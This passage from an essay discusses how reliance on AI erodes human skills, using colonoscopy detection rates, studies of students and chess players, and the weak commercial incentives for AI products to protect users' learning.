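The ability to spot growths that the software hasn't marked needs the most protection, because doctors may stop searching for themselves when the software is on. But doctors who practise on patients without AI will miss more growths. Suppose a doctor performs 300 colonoscopies a year, and AI raises the share in which they find a growth from 32% to 39%. If they do 30 of the 300 without AI to stay in practice, they will miss growths in about two patients whom AI would have helped. If this practice prevented a six-point fall in unassisted detection, as large as the fall in Poland, it would make up for those misses only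 if AI was unavailable for at least 35 other procedures a year.

The practice might also help the doctor catch growths that the software misses, though the Polish and Norwegian studies did not measure this. Practising on recorded procedures would avoid the risk to patients altogether. Doctors could search unmarked videos, and the hospital could include growths that the software had missed.

The test leaves out skills that people need because they are responsible for a decision. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an argument by two doctors that their profession must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They believe AI cannot take on responsibilities such as weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk. If they are right, doctors need to stay good at those judgements even when the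 AI makes no mistakes.

### Why products have little reason to protect skill

A company can easily measure whether users liked an answer or finished a task. Skill loss appears later, when people work without the product, so the company may never see it. Liu and colleagues describe current AI assistants as optimised "only for short-term helpfulness". If a product withholds an answer to give people practice, an impatient user can get the answer from a competitor.

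Users often can't tell how much they have learned, either. The Turkish students who practised with plain GPT-4 did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those who used the hint tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam performance. A company that relied on these opinions would have had no reason to fix plain GPT-4 and would have overestimated the hint tutor.

Telling people about the harm may not be enough. The chess players knew they were relying on the button too much, but their requests still rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models this problem mathematically for a junior researcher who can choose a quick project or a longer one with a larger reward. In the model, if resisting temptation takes effort, having AI available can leave the researcher worse off even if they never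 use it. But AI can also lead people to acquire more skill.

A company's interests sometimes align with its users' learning. Many chess players said the button made training less rewarding, and those who had it played fewer games. A company might have removed the button if it tracked how much people trained over 12 weeks, but would probably have kept it if it tracked success within each game. Schools and hospitals have a more direct reason to care about learning, since they depend on what their students and staff can do. Before buying, they could ask suppliers for trials that measure how well people perform without assistance.
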